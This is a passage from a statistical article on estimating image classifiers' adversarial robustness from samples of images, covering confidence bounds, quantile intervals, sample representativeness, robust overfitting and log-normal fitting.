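This bound is one-sided, so it allows the whole 5% risk of error for the possibility that the network is less robust than the bound implies. The two-sided exact interval allows only 2.5% for that possibility and so gives a bound of 3.7%.

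Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking first how thorough the methods for detecting such effects were. Here too, what the bound covers depends on how the images were tested. If a verifier proved all 99 images robust, the bound applies to the share of images that are not robust. If an attack merely failed on all 99, the bound applies only to the share on which that attack would succeed, and the share that are not robust could be much higher.

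Checking one ε also takes far less computation than finding 99 critical values, because each image needs one query instead of a search. But showing that the failure share is small still requires many images. Showing that at most 1% of the population fails takes 299 images without a failure, and showing that at most 0.1% fails takes 2,995.

### The whole curve at once

An interval for one ε is valid if the researcher chose that ε beforehand. If they instead look at the staircase first and pick the ε at which a network does best, random variation is more likely to have made the network look better than it is. They then need a band that contains the true curve at every ε simultaneously.

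The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality provides one. Its three authors proved it in 1956 with an unspecified constant, and Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, found the best possible constant for the two-sided version, which is 2:

$$P\Big(\sup_\varepsilon|F_n(\varepsilon)-F(\varepsilon)|>d\Big)\le 2e^{-2nd^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the accepted risk α and solving for d gives the half-width of the band:

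$$d=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With α = 0.05, the band extends 13.6 percentage points above and below the estimate for 100 images, and 4.3 points for 1,000. On 99 training images, the network had a robust accuracy of 49% at ε = 0.04. The band there runs from 35% to 63%, while the exact interval for that ε alone runs from 39% to 60%. The band is wider because it covers all values of ε simultaneously.

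The MIT lecture notes *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012) explain that the inequality holds for any distribution, with or without jumps. It therefore applies to recorded values, whose distribution consists entirely of jumps because they lie on a grid. Jumps can only make large deviations less likely, so the band is, if anything, wider than it needs to be.

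The band is wider than necessary at the ends of the curve, because its width is the same everywhere, although chance moves the staircase much less where F is near 0 or 1 than in the middle. Just below the smallest of 100 measured values, the staircase is at zero, but the band still allows almost 14% of the population to lie there. The zero-failure bound allows only 3% at an ε fixed in advance. The same bound holds at the smallest measured value, because the chance that more than a share q of the population lies below the smallest of n random values is again $(1-q)^n$. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves a version whose error adapts to the part of the curve, so the band can be narrower near the ends.

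Bosman and colleagues checked directly whether a hundred images are representative for five of the MNIST networks. For each network, they measured another 400 training images, none in the original hundred, and compared the two staircases with a KS test. The means were close (0.072 and 0.067 for relu_9_200, where they differed most), and no network showed a significant difference, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.995. This fits with the hundred being representative, but the test isn't very sensitive. With samples of 100 and 400, the staircases have to differ by about 15 percentage points somewhere before the difference counts as significant.

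### The perturbation size that 95% of images withstand

One can choose a share of images and find the ε that this share withstands, rather than measure the share that withstands a fixed ε. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, propose this ε as a single score for comparing networks. Their robustness margin is a low quantile of the robustness distribution, usually the 5% quantile, which is the ε that 95% of images withstand. They argue that an engineer can more easily specify an acceptable failure rate than an acceptable perturbation size.

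Call the 5% quantile $\varepsilon_{0.05}$ and sort the measured values from smallest to largest, $\varepsilon_{(1)}\le\dots\le\varepsilon_{(n)}$. The interval comes from counting. Each randomly drawn image has a 5% chance of falling below the quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the number K of measured values below it is binomial with n draws and probability 0.05. The second-smallest value lies below the quantile exactly when K is at least 2. The eleventh-smallest lies above it exactly when K is at most 10. In general,

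$$P\big(\varepsilon_{(l)}\le\varepsilon_{0.05}\le\varepsilon_{(u)}\big)=P(l\le K\le u-1)$$

For n = 100, K is between 2 and 10 with probability 95.1%. The interval for the robustness margin therefore runs from the 2nd to the 11th smallest value. If those two values were 0.009 and 0.021, the researcher could state with 95% confidence that the ε withstood by 95% of the population lies between them. This range is wide for a sample of 100 images because only about five of the values lie below the quantile, and the other 95 give little information about where it is.

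Most of the 4.9% risk of missing the quantile comes from intervals that lie too high, which make the network look more robust than it is. This happens in 3.7% of samples, when fewer than two values fall below the quantile. In another 1.1% of samples, the interval lies too low. A strict two-sided interval allows at most a 2.5% risk on each side, so at n = 100 it would have to start at the smallest value. It can start at the second-smallest only with 110 or more images.

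In a small sample, even the smallest measured value is too likely to lie above the 5% quantile to serve as its lower confidence limit. All n values lie above the quantile with probability $0.95^n$, which is 2.62% for 71 images and 2.49% for 72. A two-sided 95% interval that allows at most 2.5% risk on each side therefore needs at least 72 images to have an observed value as its lower limit. If only a lower limit is needed and the full 5% risk is acceptable on that side, the smallest value works with 59 or more images.

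Kielhöfer and colleagues describe their interval as having at least 95% confidence. Their formula for the lower limit doesn't ensure this, because it returns the smallest value even when the sample is too small to support it. Applying the formula to four sample sizes gives:

| Images measured | Interval (ranks of the sorted values) | Chance that it contains the 5% quantile | Chance that it lies entirely too high |
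|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1st to 4th | 63% | 36% |
| 50 | 1st to 7th | 91% | 8% |
| 100 | 2nd to 11th | 95% | 4% |
| 200 | 5th to 17th | 95% | 3% |

The paper's experiment drew samples of 10 to 850 values, with replacement, from about a thousand stored critical values for each of three MNIST networks, and repeated each draw a thousand times. Below 20 images, the intervals were erratic and often made one of two networks with equal margins appear more robust. With larger samples, the intervals of two networks usually overlapped until there was enough data to tell them apart, so the method seldom picked the wrong network. It needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust network reliably. Fitting a log-normal curve roughly halved that number.

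The two networks with equal margins were net and relu_4_1024, the pair whose ranking reverses between ε = 0.012 and ε = 0.04.

### Comparing two networks on the same images

relu_4_1024 was robust at ε = 0.04 on 66% of 93 training images, and net on 49% of 99. If we treat the first hundred images as a random sample and the two results as independent, the difference in the population is between about 2 and 30 percentage points. The sample therefore only just supports ranking relu_4_1024 above net at this ε.

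The comparison can often be made more precise by testing both networks on the same images. Some images are harder than others for almost any network, so with separate samples, network A could look better than network B only because it happened to get easier images.

In an invented example, a researcher tests two networks at ε = 0.04 on 100 images that both classify correctly:

| | B withstands | B fails |
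|---|---|---|
| A withstands | 54 | 12 |
| A fails | 2 | 32 |

A's robust accuracy is 66% and B's is 56%. If these figures came from two separate samples of 100 images, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times0.34}{100}+\frac{0.56\times0.44}{100}}\approx0.069$$

and the 95% interval would be 10 ± 13 points, which includes zero. With paired images, the 86 on which the networks agree cancel out. Only the 12 that favour A and the 2 that favour B affect the difference, and the standard error falls to

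$$\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{12+2-\frac{(12-2)^2}{100}}\approx0.036$$

The interval is now 10 ± 7 points, so A is more robust at this ε. An exact test supports the same conclusion. If the networks were equally robust at this ε, each of the 14 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either network, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. With separate samples, reaching the same precision would take about 360 images per network.

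Pairing reduces the number of images needed most when the images' critical values fall in a similar order under both networks. Bosman and colleagues measured this similarity for each pair of the 12 MNIST networks using rank correlation. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. If two networks' critical values vary equally and have correlation r, comparing their means with pairing takes about 1 − r times as many images as without it, so an average pair would need around 40% fewer test images. Pairing would hardly help with the comparison above, however, because the correlation between net and relu_4_1024 was only 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images, both the lowest of any pair.

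A paired comparison covers only images that both networks classify correctly, so low accuracy in one network excludes many images that the other classifies correctly. Kielhöfer and colleagues check whether two separate intervals overlap, which makes no use of the pairing, so a paired method might well need fewer than their 200 images when the correlation is high.

### Sampling perturbations as well as images

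The binomial calculation also works for random perturbations of a single image, drawn from the ball around it. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) builds on this to define tower robustness, the probability that a network correctly classifies a perturbed image when the original is drawn at random from the population and the perturbed copy is drawn at random from the ball of radius ε around it. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which this overall probability is the average of the probabilities for the individual images.

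For each image, they test whether the share of misclassified copies is at most a tolerance κ. The null hypothesis is that the share is larger. If k of m random copies are misclassified, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors when the true share is exactly κ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}\kappa^i(1-\kappa)^{m-i}$$

The image passes if this p-value is no larger than a significance level a. With the paper's defaults of κ = a = 0.1, 22 copies without an error are enough, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. This is the zero-failure bound applied to copies of one image. In the paper's example, 2 errors in 30 copies with κ = 0.01 give a p-value of 0.997, so the image doesn't pass.

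If a share s of all images passes, Mu and Lim show that tower robustness is at least

$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{s-a}{1+a}$$

The subtraction allows for images that passed by luck, and the factor 1 − κ allows for the errors tolerated in each remaining image. The bound counts every copy of an image that failed the test as misclassified. For s = 0.95 and κ = a = 0.01, the bound is 92%. At the default settings it can't exceed 74% even if every image passes, so a developer who wants a better guarantee has to choose stricter settings and test more copies.

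Mu and Lim applied the method to networks trained in six different ways, using all 10,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network trained to withstand most random perturbations had the highest lower bound, above 90%. A network trained on PGD examples came second, with slightly over 80%.

An image can pass the test even when a counterexample exists, so these figures are not robust accuracies. The invented 784-pixel classifier described earlier would pass almost any such test at ten times its critical ε. An image proven robust, however, keeps its class for every copy, so the share of images proven robust is a lower bound on tower robustness.

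The share s is also an estimate from a sample of images. With 10,000 images its error is about half a percentage point, which hardly matters. If 95 of 100 images passed, the exact interval for s would start at 88.7%, and the lower bound would drop from 92% to 86%. Testing more copies of the same 100 images would not narrow the interval for s.

### Why the number of unseen images hardly matters

The formula for the band contains the number of measured images and the accepted risk, and nothing else. Turned round, it gives the number of images needed for a band of half-width d:

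$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2d^2}$$

At 95% confidence, a margin of error of ±10 percentage points requires 185 images, ±5 points requires 738, and ±1 point requires 18,445. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The 12 MNIST networks took an average of three and a half processor hours per image, so at that rate ±10 points would need about 650 processor hours and ±5 points about 2,600.

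Population size does not appear in the formula because each random draw is equally informative about F whether it comes from ten thousand images or ten billion. The formula assumes an unlimited population. In a finite one, a sample drawn without repeats is slightly more accurate because fewer images remain unmeasured. For 100 images out of 10,000, the typical error of an estimated share shrinks by half a percent of its size, which is negligible. The correction becomes important only when the sample is a large part of the population. The figure of 18,445, for example, exceeds the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, and someone interested only in those images could measure them all and have no sampling error.

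The number of pixels doesn't affect the margin of error either, but for a different reason. The measurement reduces an image of any size to one number, its critical ε, and the sample is used only to estimate the distribution of those numbers. A hundred high-resolution photographs therefore give the same ±14 points as a hundred MNIST digits. The number of pixels and the size of the network do affect how long the verifier takes to find each critical ε, and whether it finds it at all.

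## Which unseen images the sample stands for

Every interval so far assumes that the researcher draws images at random from the population, which nobody can do for all the images a network will process in use. Researchers take images from a stored collection, leave some out, and make a claim about images from elsewhere. Whether that claim is justified depends on how the images got into the sample.

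### Exchangeability

Suppose a researcher has measured n images and a new one arrives. The n + 1 critical values are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged:

$$(\varepsilon^*_1,\dots,\varepsilon^*_{n+1})\ \overset{d}{=}\ (\varepsilon^*_{\pi(1)},\dots,\varepsilon^*_{\pi(n+1)})\quad\text{for every permutation }\pi$$

This means that if someone shuffled the values, nothing about them would indicate which one belonged to the new image. The new image is therefore equally likely to have any rank in robustness. After 99 measurements, the chance that the next image is less robust than all of them is 1 in 100, ignoring ties.

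Exchangeability depends on the selection procedure, so a researcher can't establish it from the measured values alone. If the researcher shuffles a collection and measures the first hundred images, the rest of the collection is exchangeable with them. A photograph from a different camera isn't exchangeable with those hundred images, even if it shows the same kind of traffic sign.

The binomial intervals also require independent draws. If a researcher picks one person at random and measures 100 digits in that person's handwriting, those digits are exchangeable with the same person's other digits, but not with other people's. More digits would improve the estimate for this one writer. But an interval for the whole population of writers based on n = 100 would be much too narrow, because the sample contains only one writer.

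### The first hundred MNIST images

Something close to this example happened with MNIST. Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 images from the training set and the first 100 from the test set, but the images in those sets are not in random order. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced every MNIST digit to its writer, either a high-school student or a US Census Bureau employee.

The first 5,001 test images appear to be a random selection of digits written by 250 students. The other 4,999 are in their original order, come from only 48 Census employees, and are much cleaner. The first hundred test images are therefore a reasonable random sample of the students' digits and contain none of the employees'. The employees' digits contribute little to the total test error, so networks may well be more robust on them too. If so, the first hundred images make a network look less robust than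 it is on the full test set.

Students' and employees' digits alternate for most of the training file. The students' digits are in random order, but the employees' digits are in their original order, which groups them by writer. The 48 employees in the test set wrote about 104 digits each. At that rate, about 50 of the first 100 training images probably come from a single employee. A sample of those 100 images would then use one person's handwriting to represent some 300 employees.

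The comparison with 400 further training images, which Bosman and colleagues describe as random, is somewhat reassuring. The KS test would probably have shown a significant difference if the one employee's handwriting had badly distorted the curves. Shuffling the file first would have avoided the problem with no downside. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Bosman and colleagues did draw the images at random, and for GTSRB they drew separately from each class of sign, so that the sample could not by chance contain only one kind.

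### Leaving images out

Misclassified images can be left out of the sample if the claim is only about correctly classified ones. But someone who uses the network on a new image doesn't know its true class, so they can't tell whether the claim covers that image. The share of all images that the network classifies correctly and that also withstand ε is its accuracy multiplied by R(ε). For example, the MNIST network called nn has a test accuracy of 75.7%, so if 95% of its correctly classified images withstand some ε, only 72% of all images are both correctly classified and robust at that ε.

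Leaving out misclassified images also means that networks are compared on different populations. The conventionally trained relu_4_1024 classified 93 of the hundred test images correctly, and the PGD-trained version only 77. If the additional excluded images were the least robust ones, the mean critical ε would rise without any image becoming more robust. Removing 16 of 93 images could raise the conventional network's mean from 0.073 to at most 0.073 × 93/77, or 0.088, while the PGD-trained network had a mean of 0.290. Selection therefore explains little of this improvement, although it could fully explain a small one.

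Selection by the verifier is a bigger problem. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, only 18 of 47 images have recorded values. Bosman and colleagues declined to add easily verified images until they had 100. Doing so would have reduced the margin of error from about ±23 percentage points to ±10, but the estimate would have covered only the robust accuracy of solvable images. Counting the 29 unsolved images first as failures and then as robust gives a valid range for the sample's robust accuracy, but that range is 62 points wide.

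### Training images and test images

Bosman and colleagues suggest that measuring training images is enough to analyse a network's overall robustness. An obvious reason to doubt this is that the network was fitted to these images and not to any others, so they aren't exchangeable with new images. The two robustness distributions could still be similar enough for practical purposes. The main evidence that they are comes from the KS tests on the 12 MNIST networks, which found no significant differences.

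How much this evidence is worth depends on what the tests could have detected. With n training and m test images, the KS test at the 5% level reports a difference when the largest distance between the two staircases exceeds about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

Most of the networks had around 97 training images and 97 test images, which gives a threshold distance of 0.195. If the true curves were that far apart, the test could still miss the difference almost half the time. The distance would have to be about 0.25 for an 80% chance of detection. If a network were robust on 60% of training images and 45% of test images at some ε, the test would miss the difference more often than not.

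Estimating the difference in robust accuracy between two groups of images is more informative than testing whether it is zero. With 97 images in each group and accuracies near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference at one ε extends about 14 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way requires about 770 images per group.

The mean critical ε was higher on training images for ten of the 12 networks and equal, after rounding, for the other two. On average it was 7% higher. The 12 comparisons all use the same 200 images, so they are not independent evidence of a small training effect. If the hundred test images happen to be slightly harder, most of the networks will have a lower mean on them. The handwriting also differs between the two sets, since the test images all come from students and about half of the training images come from one Census employee.

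Five of the networks also have results for 400 further training images. Averaged over these five, the mean critical ε is 0.056 on the first hundred training images, 0.055 on the further 400 and 0.052 on the test images. Most of the difference between training and test images therefore remains with the larger training sample, but it is still small enough to be due to chance.

Leaving out misclassified images can also hide a difference between the training and test sets. The conventionally trained 7_1024 network for GTSRB classified 98.2% of all training images correctly but 79.4% of test images. Its mean recorded ε was 0.007 on both sets. If half of the correctly classified images in each set withstood a given ε, the two robustness distributions would agree at that ε, even though 49% of all training images and 40% of all test images would be both correctly classified and robust.

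### Networks trained on adversarial examples

The gap between training and test images can be far larger after adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, attacked networks with PGD at regular intervals during such training. The robust error, the share of images that the network gets wrong under attack, kept falling on the training images but reached a minimum and then rose on the test images. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives robust test errors under ℓ∞ perturbations. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

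| Dataset | ε | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust overfitting does not show up in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error on unaltered test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Rice and colleagues point out that robust overfitting cannot be detected on the training set either, so someone who measures only training images would miss it.

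Their figures count misclassified images as failures, but the conclusion is the same without those images. Among correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, robust accuracy fell from 66% (56.8/86.1) to 56% (48.6/86.6). *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that the images that lose their robustness late in training are mostly still classified correctly when unaltered, but accuracy on them collapses as the perturbation grows. The paper attributes this to the network fitting noise in the training images, which distorts the boundary between classes near these test images.

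The gap varies widely. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that, under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 47% accuracy on test images, about 50 points less than on training images. On MNIST, the same kind of training gave around 90% and a relatively small gap. The MNIST result is consistent with Bosman and colleagues finding no significant difference for their adversarially trained MNIST networks, and the contrast with CIFAR-10 suggests that their finding depends on how easy MNIST is.

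Newer training methods have much smaller gaps. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo and colleagues (2026) report gaps on CIFAR-10 of 2.9 points for their own method and 3.5 for an earlier one. On ImageNet the gaps were 8.7 and 9.5 points, and with a different CIFAR-10 architecture they were 3.0 and 6.3. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe when the perturbations used in training are large and less pronounced at 2/255. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 networks on seven datasets and found that adversarial training improves robustness but widens the gap between training and new data. Methods that train on random perturbations had smaller gaps. Because gaps range from about 3 to 50 points, no standard correction would turn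 a training-set result into a test-set result.

Even on MNIST, the most fragile test images may be less robust than the most fragile training images. Bosman and colleagues also trained relu_4_1024 on examples from a fast one-step attack. For this network, the lowest critical ε was 0.077 among 97 training images and 0.017 among 100 test images. The KS test did not detect this difference because it responds mainly to differences in the middle of the curves.

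Test images are therefore the better choice. If there are too few, training images are defensible for a conventionally trained network, but only if someone has checked for a gap between the two sets. An attack is good enough for this check and much faster than a verifier. Running one at a few values of ε on 10,000 images from each set would estimate the difference in accuracy under attack to within about 1.4 points. A small difference wouldn't prove that the true critical values match, but a gap like the one on CIFAR-10 would be obvious.

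Images used to decide when to stop training fall between training images and unseen ones, since the network was not trained on them but was selected for doing well on them. This selection seems to matter little. Rice and colleagues got a robust test error of 46.9% when they chose the stopping point using 1,000 images held out from the CIFAR-10 training set, and 46.7% when they chose it using the test set itself.

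### Another training run

A "seed" determines the random numbers that training starts from, so measurements of one network may not apply to another trained with a different seed. Le and Cao, in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopping each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They trained ten more to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84%. For each network, they measured certified robustness, the share of the first 100 test images that α,β-CROWN could prove robust within five minutes.

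The ten MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Their certified robustness at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Randomly selecting 100 images would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points, so the networks themselves differ. Some of them may simply be easier to verify, because a time-out counts as a failure.

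The choice of ε exaggerates the variation between networks. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. If two networks had curves of the same shape, but one was shifted 0.001 to the right, their certified robustness would differ by about 30 points at ε = 0.007. The standard deviation of 28.9 points could therefore reflect differences of only about 14% in the networks' typical critical ε.

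Le and Cao also asked whether a network that does well on some images does well on others. They split the 100 images in half and calculated the correlation between the ten networks' scores on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST. For Mars frost it was as low as 0.311, so they conclude that a "lucky" seed may not keep its advantage on new images.

Halves of only 50 images would produce a weak correlation by chance, however, if the networks hardly differ. Let p be the average certified robustness and S the standard deviation between networks, both as fractions. Assume that each network is equally robust on both halves apart from sampling error. The variance of a score on 100 images is the true variance between networks, τ², plus a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/100. On 50 images the sampling variance doubles. The expected correlation between the halves is then

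$$r=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+p(1-p)/50},\qquad \tau^2=S^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{100}$$

For Mars frost at ε = 0.0006, p is 0.621 and S is 0.059. The sampling variance on 100 images is 0.00235, which is already two-thirds of S² = 0.00348. This leaves τ² = 0.00113 and an expected correlation of 0.00113/(0.00113 + 0.00471), or 0.19. The same calculation for all the published results gives:

| Dataset | ε | Average | Standard deviation | Expected correlation | Reported correlation |
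|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.94 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.94 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.92 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.34 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.05 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.19 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.23 | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.18 | 0.576 |
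| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.71 | 0.733 |

Every reported correlation is higher than the expected one. One likely reason is that the formula overstates the sampling error, because all ten networks faced the same images and some images are easy or hard for all of them. A correlation from ten networks is also very imprecise, and the 95% interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Sampling error alone can therefore explain the weak Mars frost correlations. Those networks differ too little for 50 images to rank them reliably, so the weak correlations are not evidence that robustness fails to carry over to new images.

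The large differences between MNIST networks matter more than the correlations for the argument about measuring a hundred images, because results on a hundred images apply only to the network tested. Predicting the robustness of the next network trained in the same way requires a sample of networks, and each network counts as one observation however many images it is tested on. Ten MNIST networks with a standard deviation of 28.9 points give an average of 54%, plus or minus 21 points, and testing more images per network would barely narrow this range.

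When a developer picks the best-scoring of several networks, its score is partly luck and overstates its robustness. For Mars frost at ε = 0.0006, the best of ten networks would typically score about nine points above average, but by the same calculation, up to six of those points would disappear on new images. The developer should therefore measure the chosen network again on images not used to select it.

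### Changed conditions

A network in use often receives images that differ systematically from those in the collection, for example because of fog or a different camera. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how such differences affect adversarial robustness. They attacked 706 networks trained to be robust, first on the usual test images, then on new collections with the same classes and on the original images with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions.

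Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and 27 points for ImageNet networks at ε = 4/255. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the drop was 30 points for fog, 32 for changed contrast and 38 for CIFAR10-R, one of the new collections. These drops are larger than the typical ±10-point margin of error for a random sample of a hundred images at a single ε, and a larger sample of the original images would not reveal them.

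Part of the drop is a loss of ordinary accuracy, because Li and colleagues count misclassified images as failures. The accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network in their ranking fell from 93.2% to 76.0% on unaltered images and from 70.7% to 44.4% under attack. Among images it classified correctly when unaltered, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 76% to 58%. Leaving out the misclassified images therefore reduces the drop from 26 points to 17 or 18.

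Li and colleagues also found that, across networks, robustness on the usual images predicts robustness on changed ones quite well, roughly along a straight line. This could give a first estimate of a new network's robustness under a change that other networks have already been tested under. But individual networks can fall far from the line. Under one kind of random noise, the average drop was 9 points, but the drop was 46 points for a network trained with a method called HAT.

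If a researcher knows how the population has changed, weighting the measured images differently can sometimes repair the sample. For a fixed network, an image's critical ε doesn't depend on how often such images occur. If only the mix of known groups changes, the new robust accuracy is

$$R_{\text{new}}(\varepsilon)=\sum_g w_g\,R_g(\varepsilon)$$

where $R_g$ is the robust accuracy in group g and $w_g$ is the group's share of the new population.

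Suppose a sample contains 80 daytime photographs of traffic signs, of which 72 withstand perturbations of some size ε, and 20 night-time ones, of which 10 do. The overall robust accuracy is 82%. If half of the photographs in use are taken at night, reweighting the sample to match gives an estimate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. This estimate is less precise, because half of it depends on only 20 images. The loss of precision is usually measured by the effective sample size, $(\sum_i v_i)^2/\sum_i v_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the weight of image i. Each daytime image has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night-time image 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the effective sample size is 64, compared with 100 if all the images were weighted equally.

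Weighting can't show how robust the network is on kinds of images missing from the sample, such as photographs of signs in snow. The first hundred MNIST test images include no digits written by Census employees, so no weighting of those images can show how robust a network is on the employees' digits. Weighting also fails if the images within a group change, for example because a scratched lens makes all night-time photographs harder to classify. The researcher then has to measure the network's robustness on some of the new images.

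### An attacker who picks the image

The critical ε accounts for an attacker who chooses the worst possible perturbation, while a robustness distribution treats the image itself as a random draw. This fits an attacker who has to work with whatever image comes along, but many attackers can choose the image. For example, someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can try a folder of pictures and submit the one that needs the smallest change.

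Such an image is not exchangeable with the measured ones, because the attacker selected it for its low critical ε. If a share R of the population withstands ε and the attacker has m independently drawn images to choose from, the chance that at least one of them can be attacked successfully is

$$1-R(\varepsilon)^m$$

If robust accuracy is 95%, the chance that an attacker can find at least one vulnerable image among those drawn independently at random from the population is 5% for one image, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. An attacker who can choose any image in the population needs only one whose critical ε is below the allowed perturbation size.

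The attacker can find a suitable image without a verifier by running a fast attack on each candidate. An attacker without access to the network can look for fragile images on a similar one. The critical values of the same images were moderately correlated across the 12 MNIST networks, so an image that is fragile for one network is somewhat more likely to be fragile for another.

A sample with no failures is much weaker evidence of safety against an attacker who can choose among images than against one who takes them as they come. Seeing no failures in 99 images can't rule out a failure rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 images to choose from would have a 95% chance of finding at least one on which the network fails.

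## Fitting a log-normal distribution to reduce the number of images

The 5% quantile of a robustness distribution is hard to estimate from a hundred images because only about five of them fall below it. If the critical values follow a log-normal distribution, the other 95 images also help estimate it. Kielhöfer and colleagues use this assumption to compute a second interval for the robustness margin, in addition to the one based on order statistics.

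They define this margin, $\varepsilon_\sigma$, for any acceptable failure share σ, not only for 5%:

$$P(\varepsilon^*<\varepsilon_\sigma)=\sigma,\qquad\text{so that } R(\varepsilon_\sigma)=1-\sigma$$

They note that some tasks need a σ much smaller than 0.05.

### Why an assumed shape saves images

A log-normal distribution has only two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation λ of the logarithm of the critical ε. Together they determine every quantile:

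$$\ln\varepsilon_\sigma=\mu+z_\sigma\lambda$$

Here $z_\sigma$ is the σ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is −1.645 for σ = 0.05. Even a very robust image helps locate the 5% quantile, because it improves the estimates of μ and λ. With order statistics, the same image only counts as one more value above the quantile.

The size of the saving follows from two large-sample formulas. Shieh (2018), in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman’s approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*, discusses the one for a fitted normal quantile. Applied to the logarithms, it gives a variance of about

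$$\frac{\lambda^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac{z_\sigma^2}{2}\Big)$$

The 1 comes from the error in the estimated mean and the other term from the error in the estimated standard deviation. For an order statistic near the same quantile, the variance is about

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma(1-\sigma)}{\varphi(z_\sigma)^2}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Far from the centre the curve is low, so few values lie near the quantile and the variance is large. The ratio of the two variances is the number of images that the order statistic needs for each image used in a fit:

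| Quantile | Variance factor, fitted log-normal | Variance factor, order statistic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (median) | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 2.92 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 2.35 | 4.47 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 3.71 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 5.77 | 88.1 | 15 |

Fitting a log-normal distribution roughly halves the number of images needed to estimate the 5% quantile. The reduction appears larger at lower quantiles, but estimates of those depend more on the log-normal assumption. A sample of 100 images probably contains none below the 0.1% quantile, so a fitted value for that quantile is extrapolated from more robust images.

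### The interval for the robustness margin

Let $y_i=\ln\varepsilon^*_i$ be the logarithms of the measured values, $\bar y$ their mean and s their standard deviation. The obvious estimate of $\ln\varepsilon_{0.05}$ is $\bar y-1.645\,s$. To find its uncertainty, consider

$$\frac{\bar y-\ln\varepsilon_\sigma}{s/\sqrt n}=\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar y-\mu)/\lambda-\sqrt n\,z_\sigma}{s/\lambda}$$

The numerator on the right is a normal variable with variance 1 and mean $-\sqrt n\,z_\sigma$. The denominator varies around 1 because s is only an estimate of λ. Their ratio follows a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter $\delta=-\sqrt n\,z_\sigma$, whatever μ and λ are. If $t_q$ is the q-quantile of that distribution, the 95% interval is

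$$\exp\Big(\bar y-t_{0.975}\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\Big)\ \le\ \varepsilon_\sigma\ \le\ \exp\Big(\bar y-t_{0.025}\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\Big)$$

$$\text{with}\quad \bar y=\frac1n\sum_i\ln\varepsilon^*_i,\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i(\ln\varepsilon^*_i-\bar y)^2$$

Kielhöfer and colleagues print formulas that differ from these in two ways. They average the raw critical values, although they specify logarithms in the surrounding text, and they divide by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation.

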